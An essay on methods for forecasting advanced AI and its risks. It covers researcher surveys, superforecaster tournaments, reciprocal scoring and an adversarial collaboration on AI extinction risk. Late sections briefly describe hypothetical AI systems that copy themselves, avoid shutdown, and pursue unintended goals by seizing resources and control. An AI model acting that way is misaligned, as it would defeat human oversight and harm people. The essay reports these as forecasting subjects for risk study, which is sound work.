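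The formula would be risky to use on forecasts about advanced AI. Experts who read the same papers share much of their evidence, so a should be close to 1, but nobody has a set of resolved questions about AI catastrophes from which to estimate it. The choice of a greatly affects small probabilities. If a is 2.5, an average forecast of 5% becomes 0.06%.

### Markets against scored polls

The tournament also allowed a much larger test of markets than Graefe and Armstrong's experiment with students. For *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Pavel Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to either a market or a "prediction poll", in which people stated probabilities and received Brier scores. The forecasts covered 261 events over two seasons.

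Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the poll forecasts. But polls of teams beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then adjusted the result. The polls' advantage was largest at the start of long-running questions.

In the third season the project also asked 535 traders to state a probability whenever they placed an order. This allowed a cleaner comparison of prices with stated probabilities, because both came from the same people, who had seen the same information. The table shows the results as the researchers improved their method of combining the stated probabilities for 113 events.

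| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Simple average of stated probabilities | 0.283 |
| Average of the most recent fifth only | 0.249 |
| The same, with more weight for accurate forecasters | 0.217 |
| The same, pushed outward with a = 2 | 0.210 |

The final difference between 0.210 and 0.227 could easily be due to chance. But the table suggests that much of a market's advantage over a simple average comes from how it combines opinions. Its price responds to the latest trades, and people who have traded well have more money to trade with. An organiser can get similar benefits by combining forecasts with a formula. Averaging the market price with the combined probabilities also did significantly better than the price alone, so the traders evidently knew something their trades had not conveyed.

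Choosing the right forecasters mattered more than choosing between a market and a poll. In the final season, Atanasov and colleagues compared both methods on 136 questions, with lower scores indicating greater accuracy. Ordinary forecasters scored 0.215 in the market and 0.203 in team polls. Superforecasters scored 0.173 and 0.156, although there were only about a third as many of them. Even a simple average of the superforecasters' estimates beat the full aggregation formula applied to ordinary teams. However, finding superforecasters had taken several seasons of questions that resolved quickly.

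### Accuracy over decades

Half of the tournament's questions lasted 82 days or less, and in the first two years none stayed open for more than 418 days. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters estimated the risk from AI by 2100, a period nearly seventy times as long as the longest of those early questions. Nobody has yet been able to test whether their advantage holds for forecasts that far ahead.

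Tetlock's earlier study gives some reason to doubt long-range forecasts. In their 2015 book on superforecasting, Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner wrote that the experts' accuracy declined towards chance as their forecasts approached five years ahead. But some things change slowly enough to be easier to predict. In 2023 Tetlock, Christopher Karvetski and colleagues published an analysis of forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. As forecasts looked further ahead, accuracy also fell faster on subjects where specialists had no advantage.

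A nuclear programme takes years and needs facilities that are hard to hide, so a specialist has something to observe long before the first bomb. Parts of AI forecasting are similar. Someone who knows which chip factories and power stations are under construction can predict a good deal about the computing power available in five years. A new training method is much harder to foresee because it may need no visible preparation.

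Old technology forecasts are another source of evidence. In 2002 Richard Albright reviewed a hundred innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had said in 1967 were "very likely" by the end of the century. Fewer than half of the forecasts were good and timely, but in computing and communications the figure was about 80%. In 2013 Shannon Fye and colleagues examined a larger collection and also found that forecasts about computers and robots did better than most. Forecasts based on quantitative methods were more accurate than those based on judgement, and predicted dates were too late about as often as too early.

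The success in forecasting computers is encouraging, but it may owe a lot to the steady fall in the cost of computing, which made faster and smaller machines a safe prediction. RAND's panel had much more trouble in 1964 predicting what computers would be able to understand, and a forecast of human-level AI depends on both the hardware and that understanding.

In 2019, Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, reviewed the evidence on forecasts of ten years or more and found it largely inconclusive. Most old forecasts were too vague to score, and few included probabilities, so researchers cannot check their calibration. It is also hard to tell whether a forecaster who was right was skilled or had predicted something easy. The tournaments solved these problems for short-term questions by fixing the wording in advance, asking for probabilities and giving many people the same questions.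 Researchers can do the same for questions about 2050, but they cannot score the answers until then.

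## Surveys of AI researchers, 1972–2023

In surveys of AI researchers, each researcher fills in a questionnaire once, alone, and the organisers combine the answers afterwards. Respondents don't see each other's estimates or reasons, as they would in a Delphi study, and their forecasts aren't scored, as they would be in a tournament. Answering alone prevents the conformity and cascades that mislead many discussions, but it also means that no colleague can point out a misread question or an overlooked important fact.

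### The early polls

Sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or near AI estimated in 1972 how long it would take to build a computer with the intelligence of an adult human. Donald Michie published the results, but it is unclear whether he also ran the poll (AI Impacts, 2015).

Respondents could choose 5, 10, 20, 50 or more than 50 years. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reprints the results as percentages, but they add up to 62, so they are probably numbers of people. If so, 18 people expected such a computer within 20 years, 19 chose 50 years and 25 expected it to take longer. The median answer was 50 years, or 2022. The options were coarse, and AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* points out that someone who expected 35 years may have rounded up to 50.

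Even so, this is more cautious than the field's early reputation would suggest. Open Philanthropy (2016) cites a claim that John McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade.

AI specialists also took part in the Delphi study published in 1973, but AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) lists no further survey until 2005. Several of the next polls took place at conferences, and the results depended heavily on the conference. At a 2006 meeting at Dartmouth College to mark the field's fiftieth anniversary, 123 people voted on the earliest date at which machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence; 41% chose more than 50 years and another 41% chose "never". At a 2009 conference on AGI, 21 people estimated when there would be an even chance of a machine passing the Turing test, which requires it to pass for a human in conversation.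 Their median answer was 2040. That is an easier target, but people who attend a conference on AGI are also more likely to think AGI is achievable soon.

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom tried to reach a wider range of people in 2012 and 2013. They asked when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They received 170 answers, a response rate of 31%. The median year for a 50% chance was 2040 among 72 people from two AGI conferences, 2048 among 43 people from a conference on the philosophy of AI, and 2050 both among 26 members of the Greek AI association and among 29 of the 100 most cited authors in AI. The overall median was also 2040, largely because the AGI group supplied more than two-fifths of the answers.

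Müller and Bostrom also left out anyone who ticked "never". Only seven people did so for the 50% date, but 28 did for the 90% date, so the reported median of 2075 for a 90% chance is probably too early.

### Experts and laypeople

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 published predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and found no clear difference between experts' predictions and laypeople's. More than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and recent predictions looked much like older ones that had already failed.

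This is a good reason to doubt any single expert who names a date, but it applies less clearly to surveys. Armstrong and Sotala studied predictions that people had chosen to publish, which tend to be earlier than survey answers, and they counted Michie's whole poll as one prediction. Experts and laypeople did differ in a 2017 survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, though the difference does not show which group is right. The median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2061 among 200 AI experts and 2039 among 548 non-experts, according to AI Impacts.

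Surveys have not always placed human-level AI the same number of years away. The median forecast was 50 years away in 1972 and about 27 years away in Müller and Bostrom's survey. The predicted date hardly changed between the surveys that AI Impacts ran in 2016 and 2022, so the predicted wait shortened by about seven years in six years.

### How the AI Impacts surveys work

AI Impacts chose a more clearly defined group, people who had recently published at leading AI conferences. It sent its 2022 survey to half the authors from two conferences, and in 2023 it invited every author it could reach from five conferences and a journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results of both surveys. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the paper in October 2025.

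The surveys contain two questions about human-level AI. One is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other is about full automation of labour (FAOL), which means that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents to both are told to ignore jobs where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

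| Survey | People who took part | Response rate | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | Year with a 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 or 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

(Grace and colleagues give both FAOL dates for 2016.)

The 2023 survey produced its dates as follows:

1. The organisers emailed about 20,000 researchers, offered them $50 each, and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress".
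2. The survey software assigned each person a wording at random. Some people received the HLMI question and others the FAOL question. Half named the number of years until the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90% (fixed probabilities). The other half gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years, or 10, 20 and 50 years for FAOL (fixed years).
3. Each person's answer therefore consisted of three pairs, each with a probability and a year. The organisers discarded impossible answers, such as a lower chance by a later date.
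4. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's three pairs, to estimate that person's probability for every other year.
5. They averaged everyone's probabilities for each year. The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

The curve in step 4 comes from the gamma distribution, which statisticians often use for waiting times. It gives the probability that the event happens within t years as

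F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) uᵏ⁻¹e⁻ᵘ du.

Here k sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it over a longer or shorter period, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes it approach 100% eventually. If a respondent gives probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ for t₁, t₂ and t₃ years, the organisers choose the k and θ that make

(F(t₁) − p₁)² + (F(t₂) − p₂)² + (F(t₃) − p₃)²

as small as possible.

Suppose a respondent gives HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50, which were the median answers to the fixed-probabilities question in 2023. The best-fitting curve has k at about 1.6 and θ at about 15.4 years, and gives 9.5%, 51% and 90% for the three periods. It also gives a 24% chance within 10 years, a figure the respondent did not state.

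Other answers fit much less well, because a curve with two parameters cannot pass through every set of three points. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, describes a respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, where the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski refitted the data with curves that match all three points exactly, but the combined forecast barely changed.

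The method of averaging matters more, because a mean gives more weight than a median to extreme answers, including predictions that full automation will take many centuries. Adamczewski calculates that the original method gives an 80% chance of FAOL by 2843. Taking medians and combining the HLMI and FAOL answers gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. However, Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean here.

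### Years or probabilities first

Respondents were randomly assigned one of two versions of the HLMI question, and the two groups gave answers that implied very different dates. The 50% date was 17 years away for people who named years and 34 years away for those who gave probabilities. The table compares the curve from the worked example with the median answers of people who received the fixed-years version.

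| Years from 2023 | Chance of HLMI, from the curve for the median fixed-probabilities answers | Median answer to the fixed-years question |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% | 10% |
| 20 | 51% | 30% |
| 40 | 82% | 50% |

Each group had hundreds of people, so their average beliefs should have been almost the same, and most of this difference must come from how the question was asked. AI Impacts does not know which version is more accurate and gives them equal weight. The date of 2047 therefore combines two sets of answers, and an organiser who had used only one version would have published a date around 2040 or 2057.

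### Tasks or occupations

The gap between HLMI and FAOL is even larger, at 69 years, though the two are nearly the same event. An occupation is a collection of tasks or one complicated task, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Adamczewski found seven articles that cited either of the survey's dates, and six of them gave only the earlier one, for HLMI.

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) suggests several explanations, and the survey's other results help to test some of them.

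Respondents would have to be extremely pessimistic for disruption to explain the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption, so the FAOL group may have allowed for wars or other disasters. In the fixed-years version, the median answer was a 50% chance within 40 years for HLMI and a 10% chance within 50 years for FAOL. If the two events are the same and a disruption would always delay them beyond 50 years, respondents would have to put the probability of a major disruption at 80% or more (1 − 10%/50%).

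Respondents may have thought of tasks as mental but included manual work in occupations. However, they expected machines to replace AI researchers later than surgeons. When they named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, their answers were most often in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77).

Respondents may have forecast when employers would replace people, even though they were told to consider only feasibility. The published results cannot rule this out.

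Respondents asked about full automation of labor (FAOL) first had to consider four specific occupations and then name one of the last occupations that machines would master. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates. AI Impacts could test this by leaving out those questions for half the group.

**The meaning of "task".** People may think of a task as short and well defined, and of an occupation as also including judgement and responsibility. This explanation seems to fit the results best. Respondents expected AI to be able to research and write a good machine-learning paper in 19 years and to do every human task in 24. They expected AI research to be fully automated later than either, even though machines that could do every human task could also do an AI researcher's job.

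The FAOL date also depends heavily on the shape of the gamma curve. Half the group gave no estimates for years after 2073, and their median probability for 2073 was only 10%. For these people, 2116 is an extrapolation, so it is safer to conclude that many of them doubted that full automation would happen within 50 years.

### The shift between 2022 and 2023

The forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, after moving only one year in the previous six. The 2023 survey's wider range of conferences does not explain the shift, because the dates given by people from the original two conferences and people from the new venues differed by only about three months. The mix of question wordings does not explain it either, since the dates also moved about 12 years earlier among people who received the fixed-probabilities version in both surveys.

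OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, and respondents may have concluded that AI was progressing faster than they had thought. But their forecasts for specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, moved only one year earlier on average, and forecasts for 11 of the 32 tasks in both surveys moved later. Researchers seem to have changed their general impression of AI much more than their expectations about particular abilities.

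Another survey could show whether the change lasted. AI Impacts ran one in 2024 and wrote in October 2025 that the results were coming soon, but had not posted any on its blog by May 2026.

### Criticisms and replies

The most basic objection is that being skilled at AI research doesn't make someone skilled at forecasting. Grace and colleagues agree, and they regard the framing effects as evidence that even the combined forecasts may be inaccurate. The large sample doesn't solve this, because averaging cannot remove an error that most researchers share.

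In AI Impacts' *FAQ* (October 2025), Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, gives two reasons to ask researchers anyway. First, governments have to act on some guess about the future, and the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than a policymaker's unacknowledged ones. Second, the answers disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about it. The second reason is stronger because it requires only that researchers honestly report their own beliefs, on which they are the best source.

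Respondents also had very little time. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the organisers told people to expect about 15 minutes and asked for their "current best guesses". The 2023 survey took about 16 minutes, and each person answered an average of between six and seven questions about dates, giving three numbers for each. Even if they answered nothing else, they had less than a minute per number. AI Impacts tested the questions on people who explained their thinking aloud, which should reduce misunderstandings. But it accepts that the forecasts are rough estimates and that more dedicated analysis would often be a better response than acting on the exact numbers.

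Another concern is that 85% of the people contacted did not take part. If those who worry about AI were keener to answer, the survey would exaggerate how worried the field is. AI Impacts has several replies:

- The invitation did not mention risk, and 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it, so few can have left because of the questions about extinction.
- Only about 10% said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.
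- People who had thought about those effects little or not at all gave the same median chance of human extinction or a similar disaster as everyone else, 5%.

The organisers also looked up public information about 369 people who answered and 589 who did not. People working in industry were 61% as common among those who answered, and women 66% as common. People in Asia were somewhat less likely to respond than others. Respondents who had studied there expected HLMI 11 years earlier, so correcting for the lower response rate would make the combined date slightly earlier.

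These checks make a very large bias unlikely, but a modest one could still change the median estimate of 5%. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance that the long-run effects of HLMI would be extremely bad, "e.g. human extinction". If less than about 49% of the people who didn't respond would have said the same, the median for the whole group would fall below 5%, since 0.15 × 58% + 0.85 × 49% is about 50%. The survey is good evidence that concern is common among AI researchers, but not that the typical researcher's estimate is exactly 5%.

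The wording of the extinction questions causes further problems. Apart from the question about HLMI, each person received one of three versions, all of which asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts concedes that the answers do not show how much of the probability refers to literal extinction, and that some respondents mentioned other dangers. Headlines that report a 5% chance of extinction are therefore misleading. (The *FAQ* also rejects the suggestion that people who wrote 5% meant something far smaller, a doubt that arose when members of the public gave much lower figures as odds.)

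The answers to the three versions are also inconsistent. The median chance that AI would cause such an outcome was 5%, but it was 10% when the question specified that this would happen because humans could not control AI. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. AI Impacts emphasises that all the medians were 5% or 10%, and all of them suggest a risk that is not negligible. But specifying a cause doubled the median, so policymakers cannot tell from these surveys whether researchers think the risk is nearer 5% or 10%.

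## Structured argument over AI risk, 2022–2024

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within months. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to extend the tournament format to the end of the century. From June to October, 169 people took part in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and forecast the chance that AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or other dangers would cause a catastrophe by 2100. There were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, including AI researchers, graduate students in synthetic biology and think-tank researchers who study existential risk. (The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* swaps the two group sizes.)

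The tournament had four stages:

1. Everyone made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts, and they discussed and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other.
4. Each team read another team's summary of its reasoning, and its members revised their forecasts again.

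Participants could win prizes for accurate forecasts and for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The prizes for persuasion gave experts, unlike traders in a prediction market, a reason to explain what they knew. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to award the prizes for accuracy, so for distant questions they used a method called reciprocal scoring.

### Reciprocal scoring

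In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed dividing skilled forecasters into two groups that cannot communicate with each other, and paying each person according to how close they come to the other group's median. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why this might work. If everyone expects the others to try to be accurate, the natural answer to settle on is the most accurate one they can find.

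Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other could settle on a poor answer. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win money only if all three give the same answer. A lazy answer is zero, a quick web search suggests 100 million, and careful modelling suggests 500 million. If all three say zero, none of them can gain by working harder alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, they should do it too.

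This solution assumes that careful work leads everyone to the same answer. That is plausible for a question with good data and an accepted method, but doubtful for AI risk, where people can work hard and still disagree by a factor of a hundred.

We can work out when the prize rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes the answer is x but expects the other group's median to be m. They care about being right, with weight a, and about the prize, with weight b. If they dislike both kinds of error in proportion to the square, their best report is

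(ax + bm)/(a + b).

When m equals x, this weighted average is x whatever the weights, so the forecaster reports their true belief. This happens if they think their own estimate is the best guide to what the other group will conclude. But suppose they believe that a disaster has a 10% chance, expect the other group to say 2% because its members distrust predictions of doom, and care three times as much about the prize as about the truth. They should report (10% + 3 × 2%)/4, or 4%. Someone who cared only about the prize would say 2%. So when forecasters can tell which way the other group leans, the prize rewards them for predicting that group's shared prejudice.

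It can also punish people for knowing something that others don't. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams as a remedy. If each of the 50 people in the other group has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. (They also warn that friends in different groups could agree on their answers in advance, so organisers should keep membership secret.)

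In June 2021 Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on ten questions about topics such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases, all of which would resolve at the end of the month. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another could win prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a control group entered a lottery in which accuracy made no difference. The group rewarded for matching superforecasters gave central estimates about as accurate as those of the group rewarded for accuracy, and both did better than the control group. When the researchers scored the whole range each person gave, the matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group.

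This is good evidence that the method makes people try harder on short-term questions. It is weaker evidence about disputes where people already know each other's prejudices, since few people have a reputation to defend on a question such as next month's oil price.

In a more demanding trial in the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under various policies. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83, but their combined median forecast for deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the actual figure was nearly 379,000. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 participants said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though they put the average difference at 15%.

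In the 2022 tournament, the participants with the best reciprocal scores also gave the lowest probabilities of an AI disaster. This is weak evidence that the low probabilities were right, because the score measures how well people know other forecasters' opinions.

### The tournament's results

In the tournament, a catastrophe meant an event that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The table shows the median forecasts. In the experts' column, the figures for AI come only from the AI experts.

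| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

Experts gave higher probabilities of extinction than superforecasters for every danger, but the difference was by far the largest for AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the original hope that experts' knowledge and superforecasters' skill would lead them to converge on good predictions. The two groups did not converge, and months of discussion changed their views of AI very little. Their forecasts of short-term progress in AI were often similar, so they did not disagree mainly about the next few years.

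In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues collected complaints that might explain this. Participant Damien Laird noticed that team members posted fewer comments and messages as the tournament went on. Another participant, Peter McCluskey, did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also admitted he had forgotten that intelligent people could regard recent AI progress as mostly hype, so he was unprepared to argue against them. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants were new to the arguments about extinction from AI and had too many other questions to discuss.

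If these critics were right, a longer discussion among better-prepared people should have narrowed the gap. The institute tested this the following spring.

### Eight weeks of argument

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why, and try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 22 people for theirs. The 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The organisers found the concerned group partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

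During April and May 2023, the sceptics and the concerned participants read background material, argued on a private forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. All of them forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

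| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4%–55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001%–2% |

The least worried member of the concerned group still gave a higher probability than the most worried sceptic. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March, so participants were getting new evidence from the news as well as from the discussion.

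Rosenberg and colleagues considered four hypotheses about why the gap remained:

- The participants had not engaged enough or did not understand each other.
- They expected different things to happen by 2030.
- They had different expectations about the longer term.
- They disagreed about matters more general than AI, such as which kinds of argument to trust.

There was moderate evidence that the two groups did not disagree simply because they misunderstood each other. At the end, each participant listed the best arguments on both sides, and their summaries of the opposing arguments mostly matched what the other side had written. For example, both groups listed the sceptics' argument that killing every human would be very hard, and the concerned group's argument that nobody knows how to make a powerful AI pursue the goals its makers intend.

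A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* pointed out that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's case omitted the first claim on that group's list, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics had learned the individual arguments but may have missed why the concerned group started from such a high probability.

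### What a crux is worth

The participants wanted to find out whether different expectations about the near future explained the gap, so they looked for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the most promising.

Suppose someone gives AI a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. They think there is a 40% chance that a certain dangerous ability will appear by 2030, and would raise their estimate to 26% if it did. Their estimate if it did not appear must then be 16%, because the two possibilities have to average out to what they believe now:

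0.4 × 26% + 0.6 × 16% = 20%.

Whatever happens, they will change their mind by four or six percentage points. But we also want to know how much this would reduce their uncertainty. Rosenberg and colleagues measure uncertainty with the logarithmic score. Someone who gives an event probability p expects a penalty of

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

The value of the crux is the amount by which learning its answer should reduce this penalty:

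1. The expected penalty today is H(20%), or 0.500.
2. If the answer is yes, it rises to H(26%), or 0.573. If the answer is no, it falls to H(16%), or 0.440.
3. The average after learning the answer is 0.4 × 0.573 + 0.6 × 0.440, or 0.493.
4. The crux is therefore worth about 0.007.

An infallible oracle who revealed whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.500, because the penalty would fall to zero. The crux is worth 1.5% as much. A forecaster may feel that a change of several points is large, but would still be almost as unsure as before about whether the catastrophe will happen.

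The real cruxes had similar value. For the concerned group, the most informative question about 2030 was whether at least three of five named AI alignment researchers would say they had halved their estimates of the risk. The median value of this question was 2.4% of an oracle's. Several commonly debated questions had no value for the median member of either group, including whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year and whether the government would require tests of AI systems before release.

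Participants could disagree even about whether an event should raise or lower their estimates of the risk. Ten said they would raise their estimate if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070, eight said they would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would show that AI was dangerously powerful, and others thought it would show that people had learned to control it.

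### Why the best crux closed so little of the gap

A question can be informative to one person without reducing disagreement between two people. The best question for reducing disagreement was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the real world. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a typical pair, whom they call Blake and Yael.

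| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | – |
| Risk estimate now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk estimate after a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk estimate after a no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

A yes would widen the gap to 30.3 points, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all, while a no would narrow it to 19.2. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the pair's forecasts of a yes into a single probability of about 22%, which makes the expected gap just under 22 points, about one point less than now. On their logarithmic measure of disagreement, the reduction is 5.35%.

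Disappointing results are to be expected for a mathematical reason. If Blake and Yael agreed about the chance of a yes, each person's estimate after learning the answer would on average equal their present one, so the average gap would equal the present gap, assuming Yael stays more worried than Blake either way. The gap shrinks on average only because Blake thinks a yes is less likely than Yael does. A good crux therefore has to be a question that people forecast very differently and whose answer would change their minds a great deal.

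Rosenberg and colleagues describe an imaginary case that meets both conditions. Alice puts the chance of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%, but both would put it at 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and at less than 1% if it did not. They disagree only about whether the growth will happen, so by 2030 they would almost completely agree. Nobody found a question like this for the real participants.

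The sceptics' low estimates also limited how much they could expect to change them. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already amounts to 0.1%. And 2030 was only seven years away, while the forecasts covered the rest of the century.

The valuations are uncertain. Participants spent about ten minutes on most of the cruxes, and the results could be very different when they reconsidered one for about an hour. In the quick version, the median concerned participant would have put the risk at 37% if AI caused two increasingly deadly incidents by 2030. In the longer version, the figure was 17%, below the group's usual estimate. The incidents now lowered the estimate instead of raising it, perhaps because people had more time to imagine how governments would respond.

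### Conditional trees

The collaboration estimated the value of each crux separately, but the importance of one event can depend on another. A safety law might make a large difference if AI turns out to have dangerous abilities and almost none if it doesn't. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to capture this by asking experts to arrange their questions as a tree, where each answer leads to a new question.

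In the earlier example, the dangerous ability has a 40% chance of appearing, and the risk is 26% if it does. The next question on that branch might be whether governments will impose strict controls by 2040. If the chance of controls is 50%, and the risk is 16% with them and 36% without, the average is still 26%. But the tree now shows that the risk on this branch depends heavily on controls. An expert might choose a different question for the other branch.

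McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, who produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then made the forecasts needed to estimate how informative each question was. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative about extinction as popular AI questions from forecasting websites. This suggests that most public questions about AI tell us little about the risk, and that organisers can find better ones by asking experts what would change their minds. But the interview questions may still be only slightly informative, and forecasts from eight superforecasters cannot establish which questions would matter most to people who are already worried.

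### Agreement over a thousand years

The two sides agreed about more of the long-term future than their estimates for 2100 suggest. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant an 88% chance, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at the mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by a median year of 2045, and the sceptics by 2450.

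Sceptics gave several reasons for such a long delay. Some important tasks might still need people, as happened with self-driving cars. Machines might remain clumsy in the physical world, or people might decide not to use the most powerful systems widely. The median sceptic gave this last possibility about a 20% chance, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant.

At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average human wellbeing to below 4 out of 10, each caused by AI.

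| When a bad outcome happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100–2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200–3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

(Medians for separate periods need not add up to 100%.)

The concerned group put the chance of at least one such outcome during the whole period at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. The concerned group expected the danger to come soon or not at all, while the sceptics saw it as spread over centuries.

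But timing does not explain the whole disagreement, because the list of outcomes had also grown. A sceptic could reach 30% mostly by expecting AI to make people miserable, without thinking extinction at all likely. When the participants forecast the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity before 2100, the median was still 32% in the concerned group and 1% among the sceptics. Nobody has shown skill at forecasting a thousand years ahead, so similar numbers may mean only that both sides were very unsure.

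### Base rates and long arguments

The participants also disagreed about how to answer such questions. Sceptics preferred base rates, the frequencies of similar events in the past. Humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, societies usually take a long time to adopt new technology, and many predictions of disaster have been wrong. The concerned group gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments. A typical one is that developers will build AI systems more capable than people, that some of these systems will have goals their makers did not intend, that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without interference, and that the systems will therefore take control.

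Such an argument can fail at any step. If it has five steps, each with a 50% chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion has a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Sceptics reasoned this way about extinction, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had about transformative AGI.

But some concerned participants applied the same reasoning to survival. If humanity has to solve five problems to survive, and has an 80% chance of solving each given that it has solved the previous ones, its chance of survival is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but the answers differ because the two sides disagree about whether disaster requires many things to go wrong or survival requires many things to go right.

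Base rates cannot settle which of these is correct, because people first have to decide which past events are similar. The concerned group had its own precedent in the arrival of humans, which wiped out large mammals on most continents. Whether AI is more like a new machine or a new species is close to the question the groups were trying to answer.

Readers of the institute's summary argued about which side had the burden of proof. One suggested that the concerned group used long arguments because it was predicting a break with the past, whereas a sceptic could point to the historical record. Another replied that this did not make long arguments about the future any more reliable. That reader thought that an argument that fails to persuade intelligent people chosen for their accuracy is probably not good enough to overcome the usual doubts about such arguments.

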